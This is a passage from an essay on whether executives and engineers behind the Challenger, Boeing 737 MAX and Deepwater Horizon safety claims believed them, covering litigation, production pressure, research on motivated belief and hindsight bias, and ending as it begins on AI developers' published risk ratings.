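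He ruled in 2012 that general claims about BP's "commitment to safety" or "real progress" were too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He also rejected the challenge to BP's claim that safety came before cost-cutting, because the investors had not shown how the cuts affected safety. But he allowed claims about progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations, since the panel had given BP a list against which others could measure it. These were his main rulings that year:

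| Statement | Specific enough? | Scienter adequately alleged? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is BP's "number one priority" (several executives) | No | Not considered |
| BP is making progress on the Baker recommendations (Hayward, 2007–2010) | Yes | Yes |
| BP does not tolerate retaliation against workers who raise concerns (Robert Malone, head of BP America, May 2007) | Yes | No, because reports of retaliation allegedly reached him only in 2008 |
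| BP's production facilities have plans for responding to incidents (David Rainey, November 2009) | Yes | No, because the investors gave no facts about what he knew |
| BP can handle a worst-case spill in the Gulf (plans filed in 2009) | Yes | Yes, against the company but no named executive |
| The well is leaking 1,000 barrels a day (Douglas Suttles, April 2010) | Yes | Yes |

Of the ten executives the investors sued, only Hayward and Suttles were still defendants. Suttles, the chief operating officer for exploration and production, remained only because of what he said after the blowout, so Hayward was the only executive still accused of fraud over safety claims made before it.

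Ellison's reason was that Hayward had made process safety his personal mission. Hayward had promised to focus on safety "like a laser", taken a course on process safety, and spoken about BP's progress on at least 18 occasions. Ellison thought he was much more likely to have followed the subject closely, or been reckless in not doing so, than to have been innocently unaware of the problems. This is a good argument that Hayward should have known about the problems, but weaker evidence that he disbelieved his own claims, because an executive who has staked his reputation on a reform also has strong reasons to convince himself that it is working.

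Ellison was more doubtful in 2013, when he considered new allegations about the operating management system. He let the case proceed on Hayward's later and more emphatic statements, but wrote that BP had identified "serious flaws" in the argument about Hayward's state of mind, and that without further evidence these might well require judgment in Hayward's favour. He dismissed the claims against Inglis, who had sat on the same committee and allegedly knew about the same exception for contractors. Inglis had made only two statements about the system's reach, both milder than Hayward's. Ellison treated the two men differently mainly because Hayward had spoken more often and more forcefully, a difference that reveals little about whether either man was sincere.

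### How the claims about the period before the explosion ended

The investors never got to take these allegations to trial as a group. A later version of their complaint alleged misstatements on 22 dates, 18 of them before the explosion, according to a court filing published by Mintz (2016). Ellison refused to let them sue as a group over those 18. They wanted compensation for the whole fall in BP's share price after the explosion, arguing that BP had understated the risk of a disaster that then happened. Higginbotham (2015), in *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C*, upheld the refusal for the Fifth Circuit. Simpson Thacher's *Circuit Court Decisions Addressing Loss Causation and Damages* (2015) explains that a court would have had to ask whether each investor would still have bought the shares knowing the true risk.

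Mealey's (2016) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 May 2016. The remaining group claim, over statements made after the explosion, was settled, and the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates the final judgment to February 2017. Some large investors sued separately. Mintz's *U.S. District Court Holds that Certain Claims by Opt-Out Plaintiffs Are Barred* (2018) reports that the court ruled in September 2018 that some of them had sued too late. Others brought claims under English law, and their lawyers say in Pomerantz's *BP p.l.c. opt-outs* that these survived BP's attempts to have them dismissed. The group claim over statements made before the explosion failed because of how damages would be calculated, so its failure is not evidence that Hayward was sincere.

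### The flow rate after the blowout

The evidence that BP deceived the public is much stronger for what it said after oil began leaking. An internal document dated 26 April 2010 put the leak at roughly 5,000 barrels a day. Another gave a low estimate of 1,063, a best guess of 5,758 and a high estimate of 14,266. Its original date, 17 May, had been crossed out and changed by hand to 27 April. On 28 April Suttles told the press that BP's best estimate was 1,000 barrels a day. The next day he said on television that the leak was between 1,000 and 5,000, and that the difference did not change BP's response.

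Ellison thought Suttles must have known about the higher estimates, because Suttles led BP's response to the spill and explained the figures in detail on air. The case against Hayward was weaker, because the "guesstimate" of 5,000 barrels a day he gave on 5 May was close to BP's internal best guess. That guess was less than a tenth of the true rate, so BP's staff had badly underestimated the leak even in private.

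BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress, admitting that it had withheld documents and given misleading information to a House subcommittee that asked how fast the oil was flowing. Prosecutors also charged Rainey, who had assured the Senate about offshore safety. A judge threw out the obstruction charge against him, and in 2015 a jury acquitted him of making false statements to investigators. Boeing also admitted a deception, and prosecutors also failed to convict the person they had accused of it.

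BP's plea concerned deception after the explosion, and it is weak evidence about what Hayward believed in March 2010. By late April BP had a new and powerful reason to mislead people. Its shares fell by almost 7 percent on 29 April alone, and a larger spill would mean larger costs. Executives who had sincerely believed that BP's wells were safe would have felt this pressure as much as those who had not, so the later deception reveals little about their earlier beliefs. After the explosion, Suttles gave a lower figure for the spill than one BP had on paper, but the investors produced no internal estimate of the chance of a blowout that contradicted what Hayward had told the public. The plea is still a good reason to be wary of BP's own account where nothing else supports it.

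## How schedule and cost pressure shapes belief

The people who made safety claims before the three accidents were under pressure, mostly from schedules and budgets. This pressure could have led them to make false claims in two ways. In a knowing gamble, someone sees the danger, weighs it against the gain and goes ahead. In motivated belief, pressure changes which evidence people look for and how they interpret it, so they come to think the danger is small.

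### Telling a gamble from a belief

Vaughan writes that the most widely accepted model of corporate crime treats managers as "amoral calculators", who break rules when the gain outweighs the likely penalty. Some managers do behave this way, such as the executives in a well-known American price-fixing case who said they had known their scheme was illegal. But researchers can seldom observe such decisions directly, and a review that Vaughan cites, of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

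Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the two explanations:

- A gambler's private estimate of the risk is worse than the public one, so notes and internal forecasts may reveal the gap.
- Gamblers who see a deadly risk will usually avoid sharing it. The men who accepted the pressure test at Macondo stayed on the rig.
- People with a motivated belief accept welcome results quickly and question unwelcome ones, so their standards of proof are uneven.
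- If someone pays for accurate answers, a gambler has a reason to give the true estimate, but a person with a motivated belief will still give the convenient one.

Inquiries can rarely use the last test, because it needs an experiment. Private records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who knowingly risks other people's lives has good reason not to write it down.

### NASA's flight rate

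NASA set its schedule before it had designed the shuttle. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1992), the original plan was for 6 flights in the first year, 15 in the second, 24 in the third and 60 a year by the sixth, with 14 days to prepare a shuttle between missions. By 1985 NASA had cut its goal to 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission found that even nine had strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed 15. After the accident, NASA lowered its maximum to 16 flights a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

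The schedule mattered because NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself. Each flight could carry commercial satellites, so more flights meant more income. The resources did not keep up:

- By the time NASA should have had 50,000 spare parts in stock, it had received only 32,000. Budget cuts had taken $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers said they needed for the orbiters' supplies in late 1985.
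- Workers took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready for its last flight.
- Overtime reached almost 28 percent in some departments at Kennedy Space Center, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more.
- The two training simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year.

Some of this was a knowing trade-off. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, testified that managers had made "intentional decisions" to put off buying spares and spend the money elsewhere. Paul Weitz, deputy chief of the astronaut office, told the commission that swapping parts between shuttles increased the chance of accidental damage to both. But a manager could accept that risk without thinking a shuttle was likely to be lost.

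The schedule also limited what managers could know. They held the readiness review for Challenger while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found erosion in a field joint and O-ring damage in both nozzle joints. The manager responsible for the shuttle's brakes did not learn the extent of 61-C's brake damage until two days after Challenger was lost. The readiness review came too early to include these findings, so their absence from it does not show that anyone ignored them. However, Marshall had the O-ring findings in time for its own review on the day before the launch.

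Motivated belief better explains how NASA came to call the shuttle "operational". In May 1982 James Beggs, NASA's administrator, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency's highest priority was to finish developing the shuttle. Sixteen months later, while arguing for a space station, he said the shuttle was operational. He had an interest in declaring the old project finished before asking for a new one. The commission suggested that managers may have forgotten the shuttle was still experimental, partly because of past success and partly because of the image of it they had cultivated.

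After the accident, rumours spread that someone outside NASA had demanded the launch, perhaps for a live link with the crew during the President's State of the Union address. The commission questioned everyone who had played a key role and found no evidence of outside pressure or of plans for such a link. But NASA had taken on more work than it could do. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

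### Boeing's countdown clock and production line

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed production pressure among the reasons Boeing missed opportunities to make the 737 MAX safer. It described a clock in one of the programme's conference rooms that counted down to the next milestone. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the FAA-authorised representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were supposed to act for the regulator, so the survey is better evidence than the clock that pressure reached the people judging safety, though it does not show that they approved anything they thought was dangerous.

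Boeing raised production of the 737 from 42 aircraft a month to 47 in 2017 and 52 in 2018, and planned to reach 57 in 2019. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson later testified that when he told the programme head the armed forces would stop work over lesser problems, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

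If Pierson's recollection is right, a manager openly weighed safety concerns against profit. But Pierson was worried about mistakes by tired workers, and investigators traced the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft to a repair shop rather than to Renton. The higher production rates also came after Boeing had rated MCAS as safe, so they cannot explain that rating. They are more relevant to the months between the crashes, when grounding the aircraft would have interrupted deliveries. Before certification, the pilot training terms Boeing had offered airlines gave it a more direct financial reason to play down MCAS.

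### The cost of a day at Macondo

BP paid about $500,000 a day to lease the Deepwater Horizon, and roughly $1 million a day in total with other contractors and services. It had budgeted about $96 million for the well. By 20 April 2010 the well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling published a table of nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout, and judged that each had a less risky alternative. Seven of the decisions saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. The seven included accepting the failed pressure test without further checks and not waiting for the results of cement tests. The table somewhat overstates the pattern, because the commission selected decisions that added risk and left out occasions when BP spent time on safety.

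Two of the decisions show how hard it is to tell whether someone knowingly took a risk. Centralisers keep a pipe in the middle of a well so that cement flows evenly around it. Halliburton calculated with a computer model that the well needed 21, but BP had only six of the type it wanted, so its engineers flew 15 more to the rig. John Guide, who managed the well from Houston, objected that the new ones were the wrong design and would take ten hours to install, and BP used only the original six. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote to a colleague on 16 April that the job would "probably be fine" and that Guide was right about the balance of risk and reward.

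Cocales had noticed a risk and accepted it, but he was weighing the chance of having to repair the cement against the chance of getting the pipe stuck, and he did not mention a blowout. His email is good evidence that he would tolerate a poor cement job, but not that he was knowingly risking lives.

BP also sent home a team that had come to the rig to measure the quality of the cement. The measurement would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours. BP had decided beforehand that it would need the measurement only if fluid escaped into the rock during cementing, and it saw no such loss. Setting a rule in advance gives some protection against wishful thinking, but this rule let BP skip its most direct check on the cement even though the absence of fluid loss could not prove that the cement had sealed the well.

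Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, told a hearing in November 2010 that his team had found no case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. That finding fits motivated belief better than a knowing gamble. It is also consistent with a group of engineers who each saved a few hours, thought their own decision was minor, and never added up the risks.

### Experiments on motivated belief

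Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes a series of bargaining experiments in which participants played either an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000 or the driver he was suing. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence from a real case. Before negotiating, they privately guessed how much a judge had awarded and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. On average, plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants.

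The bonus makes it unlikely that participants were just posturing. A later experiment varied when they learned which side they were on:

| When participants learned their role | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the evidence | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the evidence | $6,936 | 6% |

Most of the bias therefore arose while people were reading. This is worrying for safety assessments, because engineers and managers nearly always know which answer would suit their employer before they see the data. Babcock and Loewenstein also found that when participants had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell from $21,783 to $4,674 and the share of failed negotiations fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. Telling participants about the bias did not reduce the gap.

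In *Deception and self-deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested whether people become overconfident in order to persuade others. Their two experiments had 688 participants in total, all of whom took a difficult reasoning test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, all participants privately estimated their own performance. Those who knew about the money were significantly more overconfident than the rest.

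The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others for no good reason. The more confident participants were then more persuasive, so overconfidence can be an advantage even when it results from luck.

People's opinions of their own intelligence may be unusually easy to change, so *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, examined debaters' factual beliefs at international debating competitions. The organisers assigned debaters to a side at random. Before the debate began, the debaters' answers to factual questions had already shifted towards the side they had to defend, although they could earn money by answering correctly. Hearing the other side did not bring their views back together.

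These experiments involved small sums and no physical danger, whereas a false belief about a well or an aircraft can kill the person who holds it. That danger should make people more careful. But the debaters changed their minds within minutes, and an engineer may work towards a target for years, which gives the incentive longer to act. The experiments show that incentives can change sincere beliefs, but not how often this happened at NASA, Boeing or BP.

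### Self-deception as an aid to deception

William von Hippel, a psychologist, and Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, offer an explanation for such results in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that natural selection favoured people who could deceive themselves. Liars can give themselves away through nervousness, visible efforts to control themselves, or the mental strain of keeping a story straight. People who believe their own falsehood avoid these problems, and if others find out, they can plead honest error and may receive a milder punishment.

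The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of several critics who replied in the same issue of the journal, objected that people deceive themselves only if they hold an accurate belief somewhere in the mind alongside the false one. Few of the people in these three cases meet that standard. Judson Lovingood gave Richard Feynman a figure for the risk of engine failure that was far too low, but nothing suggests that he was hiding a better estimate from himself.

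Another objection is that self-deception would help liars little, because people are already bad at spotting lies. A large 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people could tell lies from truths only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Von Hippel and Trivers respond that most such studies use strangers who have little at stake and cannot ask questions, while our ancestors mostly had to fool people who knew them.

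The theory also applies better to safety claims made face to face than to written ones. Tony Hayward had to persuade investors in person, and NASA's project managers had to defend their hardware before sceptical reviewers. Readers of a press release or a signed certificate cannot see whether the person behind it is nervous, so self-deception would have helped Boeing's press office much less.

### Bénabou's model of collective denial

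The economist Roland Bénabou explains in *Groupthink* (2013) how denial can spread through an organisation even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In his model, people care about how a project turns out, and they also enjoy or dread the outcome in advance. Each person who receives bad news can face it and stop, or push it out of mind and press on. Each person's final payoff is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × others' effort],

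where effort is 1 for pressing on and 0 for stopping. The number θ is positive if the project is sound and negative if it is dangerous, and α is the share of the outcome that depends on one's own choice. A further number, *s*, measures how much people care about their feelings beforehand.

Suppose two managers have equal influence, so α is ½. A sound project is worth 4 to each of them if both press on, and a dangerous one costs each of them 4. Let *s* be 0.4, and suppose that a manager in denial is fully convinced the project is sound. Bad news arrives, and it is true. The first manager's total payoffs, counting both feelings and results, are:

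| First manager | If the second faces the news | If the second is in denial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the news | 0 | −2.8 |
| Is in denial | −0.4 | −2.4 |

Denial brings 1.6 in pleasant anticipation (0.4 × 4) but adds 2 to the eventual loss, so it is the worse choice when the other manager is realistic. If the other manager is in denial, the project will cause harm whatever the first one does. Facing the news then means dreading a loss of 2, which lowers the first manager's payoff by 0.8, so denial becomes the better choice. Both managers would be best off facing the truth together, but once both are in denial, neither gains by being the first to stop.

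Denial spreads like this, in what Bénabou calls "mutually assured delusion", only if other people's mistakes make the bad outcome worse. If the second manager's work would still help the first when the project was in trouble, the first would have less to dread and could face the news more easily. Bénabou also shows that denial tends to spread from bosses to subordinates, because subordinates depend more on their bosses' decisions than bosses do on theirs.

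The model plausibly explains why whole teams can stay confident, but it is hard to test against real cases because nobody can measure how much a manager at Marshall dreaded bad news. Some people also resisted the temptation it describes. Roger Boisjoly and Robert Ebeling faced the evidence about the O-rings while the organisation around them pressed on, which is the worst position in the table. Under the model, more of their colleagues would probably have faced the evidence if engineers had been able to stop a launch, because facing bad news is much less painful for people who can act on it.

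### Perrow's objection and Vaughan's answer

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this kind of power explained Challenger better than culture or perception did. His book *Normal Accidents* argues that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that serious failures are inevitable. In the 1999 edition, he denied that Challenger was an accident of that kind. He argued that engineers had warned of the danger and that managers under pressure to launch had used their authority to overrule them. He objected to explaining this through the normalization of deviance, writing, "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

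Vaughan had already answered much of this in 1998. She agrees that production pressure was critical, but argues that it worked at a "prerational level", before anyone consciously weighed costs and benefits, and that it affected engineers as well as managers. On the eve of the launch, nobody ordered Thiokol's engineers to rush, but they set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before expensive preparations began at midnight. In their hurry they divided up the charts and sent them off without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that weakened the case for delay.

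She also finds that power played a part, but she places it earlier and at a higher level. NASA's leaders, Congress and the White House had agreed to make cheap, routine flight a priority, and engineers then had to judge risks in a programme that had promised it. In her view, none of these leaders intended harm or broke the law.

Silbey's (2009) review of research on safety culture supports Perrow's wider complaint. She found that this research largely ignores conflicting interests and unequal power, and that talk of culture often shifts responsibility onto workers. After the Texas City explosion, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, but the Baker Panel traced the fatigue to management's use of routine overtime instead of hiring more people. The exhausted staff at Kennedy were likewise following a schedule that other people had set.

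Perrow convincingly explains why the launch went ahead despite the engineers' objections. His account of what the managers believed is weaker, because people with power can sincerely think they are right to overrule someone. Vaughan reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. If most of the launch's opponents did not expect to lose the shuttle, it is easier to accept that George Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy did not expect it either.

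Thiokol's managers fit Perrow's explanation better. Aerossurance notes that some commentators thought the company's senior managers were worried about their bid for a new booster contract. When Robert Lund reversed his advice, he was under pressure from people with authority over his job and his company's income, whatever he believed.

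## How hindsight distorts findings about what people knew

Everyone who has tried to work out what Lund, Mulloy or Boeing's engineers believed already knew about the disasters that followed. Psychologists have found that this kind of knowledge distorts judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable to people who know it happened. A reviewer who looks at the forecast for Challenger's launch and thinks the managers must have seen disaster coming may be showing this bias. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know the exact odds the decision maker faced. For example, a reviewer might accept that a risk was 1 in 100 but condemn the person who took it only because the shuttle was lost.

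### The founding experiments

In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings. One group read only the account, and four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as true. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been.

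Among English-speaking students, those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, and those who thought the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when it was reported to them. Hearing an ending raised their estimate by 10.8 percentage points on average and roughly doubled the odds they gave it, although most of the reported endings were false.

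Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they thought mattered. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.78 among those who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkas had won.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known the ending. The effect was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. In a further experiment, students who knew an ending guessed how students who did not know it had answered, which is close to what an inquiry has to do. Their guesses were still 8.7 points too high on average.

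In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told people the odds in order to isolate outcome bias. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery for a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. The decision scored 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. The experimenters later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said they should not, but those seven had shown the bias too.

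### A flood judged before and after

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) shows how hindsight can affect a negligence verdict. In the study, 76 Stanford undergraduates heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone through the winter to raise the bridge if debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million.

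American courts often describe reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the loss. By this test, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent a year. Of the students who heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing, 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial after a flood, and 57.7 percent of them held the city liable for not hiring one.

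Some of that gap may come from the setting, since a trial encourages people to assign blame. Many estimates also clustered at 5 and 15 percent, on either side of the legal threshold, so a fairly small shift in probability could reverse a verdict.

### How large the biases are

Across studies, hindsight bias is real but usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined earlier studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. They estimated that, depending on the task, at most 7 to 27 percent of people would decide differently because of the bias, and possibly none would. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, and smaller for good or bad outcomes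 than for neutral ones. So disasters may not produce an unusually strong bias, though some legal scholars assume they do.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), studied 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference on its main test and an effect of only 0.12 when the researchers pooled all their comparisons. The other also looked at symptoms of depression, so the two may not be fully independent. Outcome bias has held up better so far. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the surgery experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

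Professional training does not seem to protect people from hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment with 84 German judges. Those who knew the outcome of a case thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. But the judges were early in their careers, and earlier studies of judges had given mixed results.

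### How a known outcome shapes an inquiry

Investigators start from the accident and work backwards, so they find the documents about what went wrong. The House report on the 737 MAX quotes emails that raised serious worries, but it includes only a small selection of the records House staff collected, so readers cannot tell how many other emails raised equally serious worries about parts that never failed.

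The Rogers Commission's verdict that the August 1985 briefing on O-ring erosion called for corrective action before the next flight is open to the objection of hindsight, because five more shuttle missions landed safely before Challenger was lost. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, an online essay, argues that preventing the accident would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings. NASA had other warnings, such as cracked turbine blades in the main engines and Rockwell's concern about ice. If a turbine blade had destroyed a shuttle first, a commission would probably have compiled damning evidence about the blades and given the O-rings a few paragraphs. The verdict survives this objection fairly well, though, because people at NASA had singled out the O-ring warning before the accident, when Mulloy put a formal launch constraint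 on the boosters.

Knowing the outcome also affects which facts look like signals. The lawyers who investigated Macondo concluded that the men on the rig had talked themselves into accepting the failed test. Readers now know that the pressure on the drill pipe was real and the quiet kill line was misleading, but the men had two conflicting readings. If the well had turned out to be sound, their half-hour watching the kill line might have looked like caution. Still, hindsight does not account for all of the criticism, because the test had failed by the standard that experts at the civil trial agreed on, whether or not the rig later exploded.

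The most serious distortion is concluding that people knew something because they should have known it. House staff came close to this when they inferred that Boeing was keenly aware of the ten-second test result's importance because the company had made repeated entries about the test. That inference assumes that the entries made the result's importance as clear to engineers at the time as it is to everyone after two crashes.

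In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen found that people make a similar error. Participants read about a farmer who lodged her workers near a river. She believed there would be no flood that year, so she spent her flood-protection money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a flood killed a worker and two children. Participants who read about the deaths were more inclined to say that she should have been aware of a substantial risk. They were also more inclined to say that she *had been* aware of one, although they had read that she believed there would be no flood. The second effect was about half as large as the first.

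Courts can make the same mistake. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) reports that in 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake killed 300 people. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) writes that an appeal court later overturned the scientists' convictions. Conklin also cites an experiment in which computer animations of an accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text and a diagram.

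### The view from inside, and its critics

The safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker argue that investigators should try to see events as the people involved saw them. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and his colleagues warning that reviewers who know the outcome simplify the problem people faced and overlook its uncertainties and conflicting demands. Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, compares an accident to a tunnel. An investigator outside can see where it leads, but the people inside could see only what was around them. He advises investigators to assume that these people's actions made sense to them at the time, and to reconstruct, moment by moment, what they could see, what they were trying to do and what else needed their attention.

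This is good advice for judging belief. For example, the full plot of damage against temperature makes the decision to launch Challenger look reckless, but nobody on the teleconference had that plot.

Critics can reply that much of the evidence predates the outcome. Boisjoly wrote his letter about the O-rings six months before the accident. Marshall evidently had Thiokol delete a sentence about cold from its conclusions in August 1985, before anyone knew that a cold launch would kill seven people. Somebody at BP changed the date on an estimate of the oil leak by hand. Dissent is especially awkward for Dekker's approach, because the dissenters didn't know the outcome either, and some of them still saw the danger.

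The approach can also excuse people who are to blame. Hiding a warning to protect a contract makes sense to the manager who does it, so an investigator who asks only why it made sense may explain a deception without recognising it. Dekker answers that explaining conduct does not excuse it. That is fair, but investigators then need a separate way to find out whether anyone withheld information. Baron and Hershey give the critics some support by accepting that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when outsiders cannot see what the decision maker knew, especially when the decision maker has reason to deceive them.

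The critics' case also has a weakness, because hindsight affects which dissenters people remember, though not what those dissenters wrote. Edward Pierson warned Boeing about exhausted factory workers before the first crash, but investigators traced neither crash to his factory. Boisjoly had thought the shuttle could keep flying in normal weather. A warning written beforehand shows that someone was worried, but investigators still have to establish who else took it seriously.

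### What each kind of inquiry had to prove

Inquiries into the same disaster can reach different findings about knowledge because they ask different questions and need different amounts of proof.

| Body | Its question about knowledge | Proof required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission | What warnings existed, and why did nobody act on them? | No fixed standard | Moore was "obviously misled" about the O-rings |
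| Congressional staff | What did the company and the regulator know, and what should Congress change? | No fixed standard | Boeing had a "culture of concealment" |
| Civil court | What would a reasonable person with these facts have realised? | More likely than not | Vidrine and Hafle were reckless |
| Criminal jury | Did this defendant have the state of mind that the charge requires? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Forkner was not guilty of fraud |

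Commissions and congressional staff can make a finding about an organisation without deciding who knew what, and the civil court could call individuals reckless without deciding what they privately believed. A jury may agree with much of a staff report and still acquit a defendant because it finds the evidence against that person insufficient.

The civil standard is probably the most exposed to hindsight, because negligence and recklessness depend on what someone could have foreseen. Suppose hindsight doubles the odds a person gives that a defendant saw the danger, as it roughly doubled the odds in Fischhoff's experiment. Someone who would otherwise have put the chance at 40 percent would then put it at 57 percent, which is enough to decide a civil case. A juror who takes "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 95 percent would convict only if their estimate without hindsight would have been at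 least about 90 percent. Hindsight can therefore still bias jurors in criminal cases, but it changes the result in fewer of them.

### How well debiasing works

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn a third group about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have gone differently, and 56.0 percent still held the city liable. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings do not discernibly reduce the bias but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might.

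Conklin suspected that the warnings in earlier studies had come too late, so he gave his before participants read about the case. Among 132 people, the warning cut the average estimate of how likely the harm had been from 56.0 to 41.9 percent. But the experiment had no comparison group that did not know the harm had occurred, so it cannot show whether the warning removed the bias or just led people to give lower numbers. Nobody could warn the members of a commission this early either, because they would already know that the shuttle had exploded.

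Making people work through other possible outcomes has reduced hindsight bias more reliably, though Conklin cites one study of practising judges in which it made no difference. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who had judged an event in hindsight gave lower probabilities when they then had to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome, so the bias is at least partly reversible.

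Kneer and Skoczen compared three remedies for hindsight bias. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome and having them consider alternatives both helped somewhat, but having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best. Inquiries can seldom do this, because nobody at Thiokol, Boeing or BP seems to have written down the relevant probability. Investigators could instead give an outside expert only the information that people had at the time. Palo Alto University mentions this idea for medical cases but notes that it would fail if the case is famous.

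### Reading the evidence of an inquiry

Although readers of an inquiry cannot forget the outcome, they can ask four questions about each document. The November 2012 Boeing email about the pilot who took more than ten seconds to react is a good document on which to try these questions.

1. **When did someone write it?** The email came more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, so it cannot show that anyone knew the later version was dangerous.
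2. **Who read it?** An engineer sent it to two test pilots, and at least four of Boeing's FAA-authorised representatives knew of the result. The programme's two leaders said they had not known. The email is therefore evidence about a small group of people, and "Boeing knew" says too much.
3. **How many similar warnings came to nothing?** The House report does not say how often a test pilot called a simulated fault catastrophic on an aircraft that then flew safely for years. If this was common, engineers had less reason to be alarmed.
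4. **What would it have meant after a safe outcome?** If no 737 MAX had crashed, the email would probably look like ordinary testing, in which a pilot struggled and engineers discussed how to rate the fault. It would still have raised a fair question about training.

The count in the third question matters more for judging what people believed than for judging what they should have done. Suppose only one in fifty equally serious warnings is followed by a disaster. A manager who expects no disaster after each warning will be right 49 times out of 50, and can be sincere. But a 2 percent chance of killing a crew is ample reason to stop a launch.

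Boeing's failure to send airlines the notice it had prepared about the faulty angle-of-attack alert looks much worse when judged by these questions. Whoever prepared the notice evidently thought airlines should know about the fault, and the manual Boeing later gave Lion Air would have been misleading even if no 737 MAX had crashed.

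## What AI developers claim about their models and what the claims rest on

Some AI developers now come closer than Thiokol, Boeing or BP did to writing down how likely a disaster is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting in ways their developers did not intend, known as misalignment. It publishes each rating, in words such as "low", with its reasons and a date, so outsiders can compare the rating with what the company's staff knew at the time.

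### The published claims

Developers publish a system card with each major model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover several models at once. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports both apply thresholds from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold is an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it.

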